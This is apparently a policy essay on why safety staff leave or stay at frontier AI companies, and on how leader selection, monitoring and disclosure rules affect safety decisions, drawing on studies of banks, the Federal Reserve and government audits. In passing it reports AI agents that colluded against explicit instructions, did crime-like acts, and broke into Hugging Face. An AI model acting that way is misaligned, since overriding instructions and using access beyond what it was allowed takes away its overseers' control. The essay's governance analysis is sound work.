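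In July 2026, staff at several AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it too. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to the list from Pacing the Frontier (2026). Some may have been thinking of a visa or their next job, and the list doesn't show how many of them worked on safety. But if nearly a quarter of signatories would support a cause their bosses supported only anonymously, exposure probably puts some people off prominent safety jobs.

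Leaving in order to speak is easier to document. Robinson could hardly have published his essay while still writing OpenAI's launch reports. At Anthropic, employees seem to have had less need to resign. Hubinger kept his job after agreeing with Coxon, and so did Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and wrote that the most senior employees are the most worried. But both were giving opinions, and a company that lets employees give their estimates of the chance of human extinction may still dismiss someone for sharing its test results.

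Korbak and Balesni describe something close to dismissal for disclosing information. OpenAI had already had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said his complaints to the board about weak security were part of the reason, which OpenAI denied.

Most of the people who left OpenAI's safety team that week also had the job of explaining the company's safety work to outsiders. Korbak briefed an outside evaluator, Balesni worked on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and Robinson wrote the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, especially as one of them resigned, but a pattern would make sense. Every new transparency demand creates more jobs like these, and the people in them see most clearly where the public account falls short of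 the facts. They are also the people a company can most easily accuse of saying too much. A careful candidate for such a job might now want its limits in writing before accepting.

### What whistleblower protection and disclosure laws could change

California's law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. METR is a private organisation, so conversations with it probably fall outside that protection, even when the company invited METR in. Korbak and Balesni would have been in a stronger legal position if they had written to the state's attorney general, but they say they did not want to be whistleblowers and thought they were doing their jobs.

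A rule set in advance on what evaluators may see, and who may show it to them, would have helped the dismissed employees more. OpenAI could still have dismissed anyone who broke it, but the argument would have been about a written rule rather than whether the head of safety still trusted that person. Today the companies' promises to work with evaluators are mostly voluntary. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord including such a promise two days before the dismissals. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

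Whistleblower protection would probably not have kept Coxon or Robinson either. Coxon objected to the race and Robinson to the company's culture, and courts can't remedy either. The protection matters more to people who are still in their jobs and have seen something specific. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published by current and former staff at AI companies in June 2024 and printed in full by VentureBeat, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. California's law narrows that gap. A safety lead who can warn the state and keep her salary and unvested shares has less reason to choose between silence and resignation. The law should therefore help to retain candid people, though it does little for someone whom no company will hire because of what she reported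 at the last one.

A disclosure law could remove one reason for leaving. Benton wants companies to report accidents and near-misses under stricter rules, reveal how fast their models are improving, and let independent assessors check their safety frameworks. If companies had to publish these things, nobody would need to resign to draw attention to them. The law would add little to anyone's personal exposure because the disclosures would be about companies. It would not have satisfied Coxon, who thinks private companies should not be making such decisions alone, however well they report them.

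### Bengio's case for leaving

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave. He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had "trained on my work". He began by writing that he had played down the dangers for years because he loved the research, and he suspects that others are now doing the same.

His first premise is that the companies can't control what they build. In well-documented incidents, their agents have colluded against explicit instructions and done things that would be crimes if a person did them. He also holds that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable, but his argument works just as well if the present risk is merely much too high.

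He then argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If that is right, a conscientious safety team can do harm, because a reassuring report can let a company launch sooner. Most of the argument rests on this premise, and there is some evidence against it. Little more than a week before his essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new version of its Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests. That decision depended on people who designed the tests and stood by the results. Bengio could fairly answer that OpenAI was by then under intense pressure over its runaway agents, and might have launched the model in a calmer year.

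Bengio also doubts that anyone above the safety teams will change course. He writes that the chief executives talk about the danger, but that shareholders, profits and rivalry constrain them. He does not expect governments to regulate in time. Many people inside the companies justify the race by saying that China, or a less scrupulous American company, would otherwise win it. Bengio rejects this because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely, so it matters less who builds them first. This argument will not convince someone who thinks Anthropic is even moderately safer than its rivals.

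The last premise is that these people have somewhere better to go. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he says it now lacks time and people, so he is a recruiter as well as a critic. The funding is also small for this industry, since Anthropic alone expects to pay about 2,000 times as much in future leases. Whether LawZero is a better place to work depends largely on whether the large companies would adopt what it invents.

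Bengio does not condemn those who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than anyone outside. But he quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at Anthropic, where people accept the race as a fact and try to do their own part of it safely. If that is accurate, some people stay more because they see no alternative than because they believe they are useful.

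### The case for staying

Most of the public arguments for staying were not responses to Bengio, and one of the clearest comes from Benton, who left. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because "less conscientious people take their place" if they stop, and they may take part in something terrible if they continue.

Their dilemma depends on who would replace them. Suppose a safety lead would persuade her company to delay three dangerous launches over the next two years. If her successor would manage two, her departure means one fewer delay, and she needs to achieve only slightly more than that elsewhere to justify leaving. If her successor would manage none, her departure means three fewer. Bengio's argument is therefore stronger when the companies have more careful people to promote.

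There is also work that only insiders can do. Joe Carlsmith led a team studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, before joining Anthropic in November 2025. Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his new job was to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. Someone at Anthropic will do that work whether or not Carlsmith does, but nobody at a university can. The need for insiders is clearest in testing unreleased models and arguing about whether to release them. A lot of other safety research needs only publicly available models.

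People who stay can also speak with more authority. Hubinger's estimate made news partly because he still runs safety research at Anthropic. Anca Dragan, who is in charge of AI safety at Google, signed the July petition, as did 533 Anthropic employees, roughly a tenth of its staff, including Jared Kaplan. It is less clear that speaking out changed anything. OpenAI's chief scientist signed too, but Nolan reports that a month later the company began training a model much more powerful than its best public one. However, the signatories had asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate halt, and by early October OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models because of safety problems.

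Some defend staying on the grounds that a safety-minded company influences its rivals. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. But CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed because it depends on Anthropic getting far enough ahead to pause and work on safety. CA23 expects a lead of less than a month, which matters to any employee who stays for the sake of that pause.

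### Do departures leave a less cautious group behind?

Resignations seem bound to weaken a company's safety work if the most worried people are the ones who leave. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument about OpenAI, telling Fortune (2024) that resignations had badly depleted the group working on the gravest risks after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike said when he resigned that safety had taken a back seat at the company.

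The effect also depends on who arrives. Suppose half of a safety team of 40 are very worried about catastrophe, and in one year five of that half leave, along with one less worried colleague. If half of the six replacements are very worried, the worried share of the team falls from 50% to 45%. If none of them are, it falls to about 38%. OpenAI did later recruit cautious people. In July 2025 Korbak worked at the British government's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and both then moved to OpenAI. Their dismissal may make it harder to recruit others like them. Anthropic could face a similar problem. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement it grew out of, which has supplied many of the people who want these jobs.

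The successors at OpenAI have safety experience. Glaese was head of alignment before she took over safety as well, and Jain had led safety teams. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Jain also signed the July petition. But OpenAI issued a statement supporting the idea of pacing AI development, so signing carried little risk for her and is weak evidence of how she would handle a dispute with Chen. The cancelled Astra launch is better evidence, because it came more than two months after Heidecke left and shows that the new arrangement could at least produce a result that stopped a product.

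The powers of a safety post may have changed more than the caution of the person holding it. Jain reports to someone who is also responsible for research, whereas the European Code's model arrangement gives the job of monitoring risk to an executive who runs neither research nor products. OpenAI may have given that job to somebody else. If it has not, a successor as worried as Heidecke could still find it harder to say no. Frequent turnover also weakens a post, because someone six months into a job has had little time to earn the trust that an unpopular recommendation requires. OpenAI set up its preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, then reassigned him and put Joaquin Quiñonero Candela in charge, and Candela soon moved on as well.

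A departure that hurts a company may still help safety if the person who leaves gains influence elsewhere, as some have. Geoffrey Irving, once at OpenAI, became chief scientist of the British institute. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, later worked at the American government's AI Safety Institute, and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Benton has joined an evaluator that OpenAI trusted to investigate its worst accident. Coxon, however, left the industry, and his influence will depend on how long people remember his warning.

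An evaluator's influence also depends partly on the companies' cooperation. METR could examine the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI let it in and gave it someone to talk to. Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending or narrowing that work. Benton will therefore be more useful at METR if some careful people stay behind to answer his questions, which would be less likely if everyone took Bengio's advice.

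### What nobody has counted

The evidence in this section covers about a dozen people at two companies. Reporters write about resignations that come with a warning about human extinction, but seldom about safety leads who leave to spend time with their children or who stay for many years. OpenAI appears more often than Google DeepMind or Meta, which may mean that it treats its safety staff worse, or only that more of them talk to the press. Without knowing how many safety staff each company employs, we can't tell whether they leave at a higher rate than other engineers. There is also no count of people who turned down these jobs.

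Companies could supply much of the missing data. If they reported how many safety, research and product staff joined and left each year, by seniority, readers could see whether safety posts are unusually hard to keep filled. Recruiters could record how many people declined an offer and why, with public exposure as one of the possible reasons. An independent body could interview leavers in confidence a year after they go, when they have less to fear from speaking openly and perhaps feel less need to justify leaving.

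To test whether cautious people leave first, researchers need to know who was cautious beforehand. The July petition provides a rough record, with 867 named signatories, most listed with an employer. In July 2027, anyone willing to spend the time could use professional networking sites to check how many had left, and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. Signing is a crude measure of caution, and some people will have signed because their manager did. But this would be the first comparison of its kind at AI companies, and it would cost very little money.

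## Do safety decisions depend on who leads, or on being watched?

Putting a careful person in charge of an AI company makes its models safer only if a careless one would have decided differently. Suppose a share *q* of the people who might lead are careful (this *q* has nothing to do with the one in the acceptance inequality). Careful leaders make a safe decision with probability *a* and careless ones with probability *b*, where a safe decision might mean holding back a model that has failed a serious test. The chance that a leader picked at random decides safely is then

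*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

A selection effect changes *q*, the share of leaders who are careful. A behaviour effect changes *a* or *b*, the chances that a careful or a careless leader makes a safe decision. In the most favourable version of the 100-candidate example, disclosure raised the careful share from a half to two-thirds. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.6, that raises the overall chance of a safe decision from 0.75 to 0.80. Watching careless leaders closely enough to raise *b* to 0.7 would also raise it to 0.80, without replacing anyone.

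| Situation | *q* | *a* | *b* | One safe decision | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| More careful leaders | 2/3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Careless leaders behave better | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Careful leaders under heavy competition | 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.01 |
| The same, with more careful leaders | 2/3 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.633 | 0.01 |

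The last column assumes that one leader makes all ten decisions and that the decisions are independent. In that column, increasing the share of careful leaders helps more than getting careless leaders to behave better, because careless leaders would still almost never get through ten decisions without a mistake. This difference matters if a single bad release could be catastrophic.

The two effects can also cancel out. If a rule raised the share of careful leaders to two-thirds but lowered every leader's chance of deciding safely by 0.05, say because staff stopped putting their worries in writing, the overall chance of a safe decision would be back at 0.75.

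Nobody has measured *a* or *b* at an AI company. There is decent evidence from other industries on whether leaders differ in the risks they take, and from public bodies on how people behave when they are watched.

### How much do leaders' traits matter?

To find out how much a manager matters, researchers have to separate the manager's effect from the company's. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) did this by following just over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies. If a company starts buying other firms when a manager arrives, and the manager's last employer did the same while he was there, the manager may well be the reason.

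"Managing with Style" first explained each company's decisions by its usual practice, the year and its finances, then added the identity of its managers. Adding managers raised the share of variation explained by more than four percentage points on average. The share rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, from 78% to 83% for research spending, and only from 39% to 41% for borrowing. Releasing a risky model is presumably more like buying a company than setting a debt level, since releases and acquisitions are both occasional decisions made by top executives.

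Bertrand and Schoar avoid calling this a causal effect. A board that wants acquisitions may hire someone known for making them, and a different manager might have followed the same orders. Their method also leaves out anyone who never changed companies, so their findings apply more to any hired successors of Altman or Amodei than to founders.

Other work gives some reason to expect managers to matter more at an AI company than at an average one. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, tracked managers in the same way and found that they help explain a company's exposure to market-wide risks. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, theorize that managers spend their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in what they are good at when the business is complex, and reduce them when it is simple. If the theory is right, a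 chief executive who understands model evaluations slightly better than a rival might end up running a very different company.

Banks are a closer comparison than ordinary companies, because a failing bank, like a dangerous model, can hurt people who have no stake in it. *Bank CEO Materialism* (Bushman, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) studied 445 chief executives of 284 American financial firms. It counted a chief executive as materialistic if he owned a car that cost more than $75,000, a boat longer than 25 feet, or a home worth more than twice the typical price near the company's headquarters. About 60% qualified. The share among banks rose from 47% in 1994, the lowest of any industry, to 67% in 2004, the highest.

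On a bank's worst 5% of trading days, about 13 a year, its shares fell roughly 0.2 percentage points more per day if it had a materialistic chief executive. In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, the difference was 0.8 points a day, or more than 10 points over the 13 days. These banks' shares also rose more on their best days, so shareholders may have been quite happy until the crisis.

Bushman and colleagues also found that risk controls became stronger after a non-materialistic chief executive replaced a materialistic one. Controls became weaker after the opposite change, though that result is only marginally significant. The controls had not begun to shift before the handover in either case. But boards may have chosen the new type deliberately. The type changed in 53% of cases where the board had forced the old chief executive out, compared with 33% of routine successions. The researchers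 therefore don't claim that materialism caused the risk.

If they are even roughly right, *a* and *b* vary a good deal among bankers. To tell the bankers apart, licensed private investigators had to search official records for cars, boats and houses. That is more intrusive than any disclosure rule AI executives face, and careful candidates would probably mind it too.

### Does a strong risk officer help?

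Bushman and colleagues measured risk controls with an index that Ellul and Yerramilli built for 72 large American banking groups in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012). The index is higher if a bank has a chief risk officer, if that officer is an executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay is high relative to the chief executive's. It is also higher if the board's risk committee meets often and includes an independent director with experience in finance.

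A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had 10.6% smaller losses on its worst days in 2007 and 2008, and fewer bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against reading too much into the size of the effect, because banks that differ on the index also differ in other ways. When they compared each bank with itself over 16 years, which removes lasting differences between banks, stronger controls still went with smaller losses.

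The result is less clear for the risk officer alone. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's standing from the quality of board oversight, smaller losses in the crisis were associated mainly with good board oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither factor had a significant effect on its own. A powerful safety lead may therefore achieve little at an AI company whose directors don't understand what she tells them.

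The chief executive seems to matter here as well. When Bushman and colleagues analyzed the index and the chief executive's materialism together, materialism still predicted losses but the index no longer reliably did. One explanation is that a risk officer has about as much power as the chief executive allows. The choice of chief executive would then matter more to safety than the choice of safety lead, even though scrutiny probably has more influence over who becomes safety lead.

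Banks that lost heavily in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk controls in later years than other banks, and did not strengthen them any faster. OpenAI stopped some work in response to its runaway agents in 2026, but the banks' experience is a reason to check in a few years whether anything lasting changed.

### When publishing decisions makes them worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that the effect of watching an expert depends on what the watchers see. In its model, seeing the consequences of the expert's decisions helps, but seeing the decisions themselves can do harm.

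In his main example, applied to an AI company, half of the company's models are dangerous and half of its evaluators are good. A good evaluator always recognises a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one. A poor evaluator guesses every time. Nobody knows which evaluators are good, not even the evaluators themselves, and they all want to be thought good.

If outsiders learn only whether each verdict was right, an evaluator does best by reporting whatever her tests suggest. Good evaluators are right three-quarters of the time and poor ones half the time, so verdicts are right five-eighths of the time on average.

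Now suppose the company also publishes the verdicts. Only a poor evaluator calls a dangerous model safe, so anyone who does this ruins her reputation. Calling a model dangerous never makes her look worse than calling it safe, whatever the model turns out to be. All evaluators therefore call every model dangerous, whatever the tests show, and are right half the time. Because they all give the same answer, the company also stops learning which of them are good. In this example, publishing verdicts makes both behaviour and selection worse.

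If a safety team gave too many warnings, managers would soon ignore them. The team can also make the opposite mistake. If good evaluators stood out by recognising safe models, the same reasoning would make everyone recommend release. The direction of the mistake depends on which answer outsiders expect from able people, and researchers who worry about extinction may expect a different answer than investors do.

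Fox and Van Weelden found in *Costly transparency* that revealing the consequences of decisions can be harmful too, when some errors do far more harm than others. Many AI safety decisions are of this kind. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a needless delay does 1 unit of harm, and releasing a dangerous model does 100. Delaying does 0.9 units of harm on average and releasing does 10, so the company should delay. But an evaluator who wants a record of correct predictions will say the model is safe, because she will be right nine times out of ten.

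Prat mentions some evidence that fits his model. In the United States, professionals watch pension fund managers closely and ask them to explain their strategies, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. An older study found that the pension funds did worse. There could be other reasons for that, and a much better test came from the US Federal Reserve.

### What happened at the Federal Reserve

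The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help with the minutes. Members believed that staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept written transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, although Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

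*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses software to compare what members said in the four years before the change with what they said in the four years after it. Its main results cover only the 19 people who were in office when the change happened, so they show an effect on members' behaviour that can't be explained by changes in who served.

In the part of the meeting where members decided policy, the average member spoke 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. In other words, members came with longer prepared speeches and argued less.

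The economy and fashions in economics were changing at the same time, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with members who had 20 more years at the Fed. Publicity should affect newcomers more because they have more of a reputation to make. Newcomers cut their questions by more than the veterans did, and the difference was equal to half the earlier average. They also kept to a narrower range of topics and became slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan. But in discussions of the state of the economy, which members could prepare for, newcomers brought more data and raised more varied topics than before.

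To weigh the extra preparation against the conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how often other members took up the topics a member raised. By this measure, newcomers became more influential, including with Greenspan. They conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. This is a reasonable inference, but the evidence shows only that newcomers' topics spread, which doesn't establish that the committee set better interest rates.

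Calomiris (2020) describes a Fed committee that settles embarrassing disagreements outside its meetings. The Fed's governors, who work in Washington, cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993 but only 4 in the next twenty years. The presidents of the regional Fed banks cast 169 in the first period and 72 in the second. Publishing the meeting transcripts probably isn't the whole explanation for the governors' change, because the transcripts covered both groups and only the governors almost stopped dissenting.

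A safety review at an AI company is a similar meeting, in which a few experts discuss uncertain evidence in front of a powerful boss. If a law required transcripts to be published, even years later, reviewers would probably read the test results more carefully beforehand. The newest reviewers would also be less likely to ask why a result looked odd, and the real argument might move to private conversations.

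### Who is doing the watching

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran, 2012) reports a randomised experiment on publicity in Vietnam's National Assembly. An online newspaper published profiles of 144 randomly chosen delegates, including what they had said when questioning ministers. On average the profiles made no difference. But in provinces where many people used the internet, the profiled delegates participated less in sessions and did worse at the next election. The Communist Party vets the candidates for these elections, so becoming known for awkward questions was more likely to hurt a delegate than to help.

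Publicity also had little effect on Swiss politicians, even though they answer to voters. Switzerland decides many laws by referendum, so researchers can compare parliament's vote with the public's on the same question. *Full Transparency of Politicians' Actions Does Not Increase the Quality of Political Representation* (Stadelmann, Portmann and Eichenberger, 2014) found that publishing each member's votes did not bring parliament's decisions any closer to the voters'. Perhaps the referendums already kept parliament's decisions close to what voters wanted.

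Brazil had better results with audits. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by lottery, sent auditors to check how they had spent federal money, and published the findings. Some municipalities were drawn more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely.

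They also separated selection from behaviour, which hardly anyone else has done. Corruption might have fallen because voters threw out corrupt mayors, because mayors wanted to be re-elected, or because mayors feared prosecution and other non-electoral costs. In their model, most of the reduction came from these non-electoral costs. In the formula, the audits mainly raised *b* and barely changed *q*. But their measure of selection covers only voters' choices, not people who decided not to stand because of the audits.

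The effect of transparency seems to have depended as much on what the watchers wanted, and whether they could act on it, as on how much they could see. In Brazil, auditors looked for stolen money, and courts could punish the thief. In Vietnam, the most important audience preferred quiet delegates. A safety lead's published record would have several audiences, including her employer, her next employer and perhaps an inspector. If the employers mostly want quick approvals, publicity encourages her to approve quickly, but an inspector who can check her reasoning and impose a penalty gives her a reason to be thorough.

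### Who decides on a release

A leader's character can affect a release only if that leader has a say in it. At OpenAI, the decision is mainly Altman's. He makes it under the Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, but the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can overrule him. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee's power comes from a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, which also lets the committee demand changes to safety procedures.

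A check like this makes it less important who the chief executive is. Suppose the committee stops 40% of the unsafe releases that a chief executive approves. If half of potential leaders are careful, the committee raises the chance of a safe outcome from 0.75 to 0.85. Raising the careful share to two-thirds then adds 0.03, bringing the chance to 0.88, compared with a gain of 0.05 without the committee.

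Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the true figure is close to 40%. Stokel-Walker points out that having a legal right to intervene is different from using it. Ellen Aprill, the tax law scholar, told him that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee also depends on the company's staff for most of what it knows about a model.

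It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer together judged whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Both were co-founders. They had to tell the board and the trust before going ahead. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, looked in the 2026 prospectus for a rule that such questions go to the board and told Stokel-Walker, "I don't think I've seen any explicit mandate". He called the choice of the five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Such a gamble depends on selecting the right trustees, who get far less public attention than Amodei does.

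The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves some release decisions to committees. It requires an "appropriate corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate before a model with certain dangerous capabilities goes on general release. It also lists several councils at DeepMind and Google that might review the company's plans.

| Company | Who makes the decision | Who can overrule it |
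|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated alternative | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, under the 2025 policy | Not clear from the prospectus |
| Google DeepMind | One or more internal councils | Presumably Alphabet's management |

Public scrutiny of individuals should therefore have the most effect at OpenAI, where everyone knows whose decision it is, and the least at DeepMind, where a council decides. Any one person's character should also matter less at DeepMind, provided that the council members think for themselves. If they all defer to Hassabis, he is in effect deciding alone.

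### Does competition leave leaders a choice?

Many people in the industry would say that none of this matters much, because any leader who slows down will lose to one who doesn't. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow the race on their own. OpenAI released its most capable model yet in the same week that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

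OpenAI's rules allow for this pressure. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. A careful chief executive who follows such a rule will still act more like a careless one when rivals use weaker safeguards.

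If competition makes only careful leaders worse, as in the last two rows of the first table, choosing better leaders achieves almost nothing. But competition may well make careless leaders worse too. If it lowers *a* and *b* by 0.2 each, to 0.7 and 0.4, the same change in selection raises the chance from 0.55 to 0.60. That gain is as large as it would be without competition, though the starting point is much worse. So however strong competition is, the argument that leaders don't matter holds only if competition makes careful and careless leaders behave alike.

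Competition doesn't always seem to make companies behave alike. Banks compete hard, but Bushman and colleagues still found large differences between them. Competition can even make boards less tolerant of some kinds of recklessness. Srivastav, Keasey and colleagues studied large banks in several countries and found that boards were more likely to force out a chief executive whose bank ran a high risk of large losses specific to it, especially where competition was greater. Boards usually didn't force out chief executives over risks shared with the whole market unless those risks became much more expensive for shareholders and the bank.

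AI companies could easily have the same blind spot. A board has strong reason to dismiss a leader whose model leaks customers' data, because those customers will go to rivals. It has less reason to dismiss a leader for slightly raising the risk of a global catastrophe, because the catastrophe would hurt rivals too and the added risk won't show up in any quarterly report.

Competition may also change who gets the job. The rise of materialistic bank chief executives coincided with laws that let American banks expand across state lines and into new businesses, which made the industry more competitive. Bushman and colleagues found no similar trend outside finance. They suggest that riskier opportunities may have attracted materialistic executives, or that boards sought them out. In that case competition would lower *q* as well as *a*, and a transparency rule would have to counter both effects.

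Leaders of AI companies do seem to have some room to put safety first. OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it remained one of the leading companies. It later canceled a version of Astra that had failed safety tests. But OpenAI made both decisions under pressure over the break-in, so they are weak evidence of what leaders would do in an ordinary year.

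A leader who can't slow down alone without losing ground to competitors still chooses what the company lobbies for. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Rules that bind every company would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of caution, so a careful chief executive has good reason to support them.

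Some safety decisions barely set a company back in the race. In September 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company did not yet have a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, but that he would like it to have one. Such a policy might embarrass OpenAI but would hardly slow its research.

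## Which disclosure rules would keep careful people in the running?

Anyone who writes a disclosure rule for AI companies, such as the incident policy Dean Ball would like at OpenAI, must decide what has to be disclosed, to whom, and when. They must also decide whether the disclosure is about the company or a named person, and what happens to someone it reflects badly on. Each choice can change who wants to lead these companies.

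### The five choices

Private finances are probably the least useful thing to disclose. A founder's fortune, unlike an Indian legislator's, arouses no suspicion, so requiring a full list of assets would mostly deter private people and favour those who don't mind being known as rich. A conflict-of-interest rule would mainly deter people who have conflicts, since anyone else would only have to fill in a short form. Djankov and colleagues' comparison of countries also suggests that disclosing conflicts is more useful than disclosing wealth.

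Disclosure rules are harder to design for safety decisions. Publishing only evaluators' verdicts encourages them to say whatever makes them look competent, as in Prat's model. Publishing only how decisions turned out counts against anyone who delays a model that later proves harmless. Publishing the reasons should suit careful people best, because they can show that a decision was sensible even if it turned out badly, though no study has tested this.

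Who receives the disclosure matters about as much. The public rewards people who present themselves well, as German members of parliament did with their outside earnings. A regulator can screen candidates more quietly, and candidates for British banking posts seem to have disliked approvals that came with a published notice. Disclosure to the company's own board would deter hardly anyone, but it achieves little if the board can't act on what it learns.

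Delaying disclosure makes it easier to bear, but perhaps not by much, since newcomers at the Federal Reserve asked fewer questions even with a five-year delay. A delay should therefore help established people more than those still building a reputation.

Disclosure rules that name only the company should deter fewer people with good alternatives than rules that name its leaders. Some Californian city managers quit after their pay became public, which is some evidence of this, though pay cuts may explain some of those exits.

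Penalties for lying deter liars, but if they also cover honest mistakes, they can deter experts too, as India's liability law for directors did.

Real proposals combine these choices in different ways:

| Option | What is revealed | To whom | When | About whom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest statement | Outside shares, jobs and payments | Regulator | On appointment, then yearly | Named leader | Exclusion from some decisions |
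| Reasons for a release | Evidence and arguments | Public | At release | Company | Criticism, or a fine for false claims |
| Delayed deliberations | What each person argued | Public | Years later | Named people | Damage to reputation |
| Confidential incident report | Mistakes and near-misses | Independent body | Within days | Nobody, once names are removed | Penalty waived |
| Fitness test | Past conduct and competence | Regulator | Before appointment | Named candidate | No appointment |

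### Conflicts, reasons and deliberations

A conflict-of-interest statement might reveal that a safety lead owns shares in a chip supplier or that her husband works for a rival. If only a regulator reads it, she loses little privacy. The main danger is that the regulator could conceal what it knows, as Russia's closed system for officials' wealth allows. To reduce that danger, the regulator could publish who has filed and which decisions each person must stay out of, and check some statements against brokerage records. Such checks seem to have been the deciding factor in Russia. But the statement would do nothing about the biggest conflict, which is that nearly everyone senior at these companies owns shares in their employer.

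Publishing reasons for a release would not create much extra work at OpenAI. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company already promises in its framework to document its safety group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. But lawyers might turn the public version into boilerplate, which would favour candidates who are good at avoiding specifics.

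One way to prevent this is to require forecasts that outsiders can check. An evaluator who thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous would then publish that figure instead of calling the model safe. Readers can score her forecast by its squared difference from the result, counting 1 for dangerous and 0 for safe, with lower scores being better. If her estimate is right, a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 on average and a forecast of zero scores 0.10, so she does better by being honest. Because the gap is small, it would take a great many forecasts to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Companies release too few models for that, but they could also forecast smaller things, such as whether outsiders will break a particular safeguard within 90 days.

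A bigger problem with releasing internal arguments after a delay is that people may move the real argument to a conversation that nobody records. A company could instead record only each person's final position and reasons. It still couldn't guarantee the delay, since a court may order it to hand over those records the following year. A five-year delay might be long enough for most trade secrets to lose their value, but also for everyone responsible for a bad model release to have left.

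### How pilots report their own mistakes

American pilots can report their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System with little fear of punishment. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the system to a 1974 airline crash, after which investigators found that people in aviation had not been sharing information.

The scheme separates the people who collect reports from the people who punish. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude writes to NASA, the space agency, rather than to her regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the FAA, NASA removes identifying details, analyses the reports and publishes its findings. In *AC 00-46E*, the FAA promised not to seek the identity of people who report. *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that the FAA also can't use the reports, or anything derived from them, in disciplinary action.

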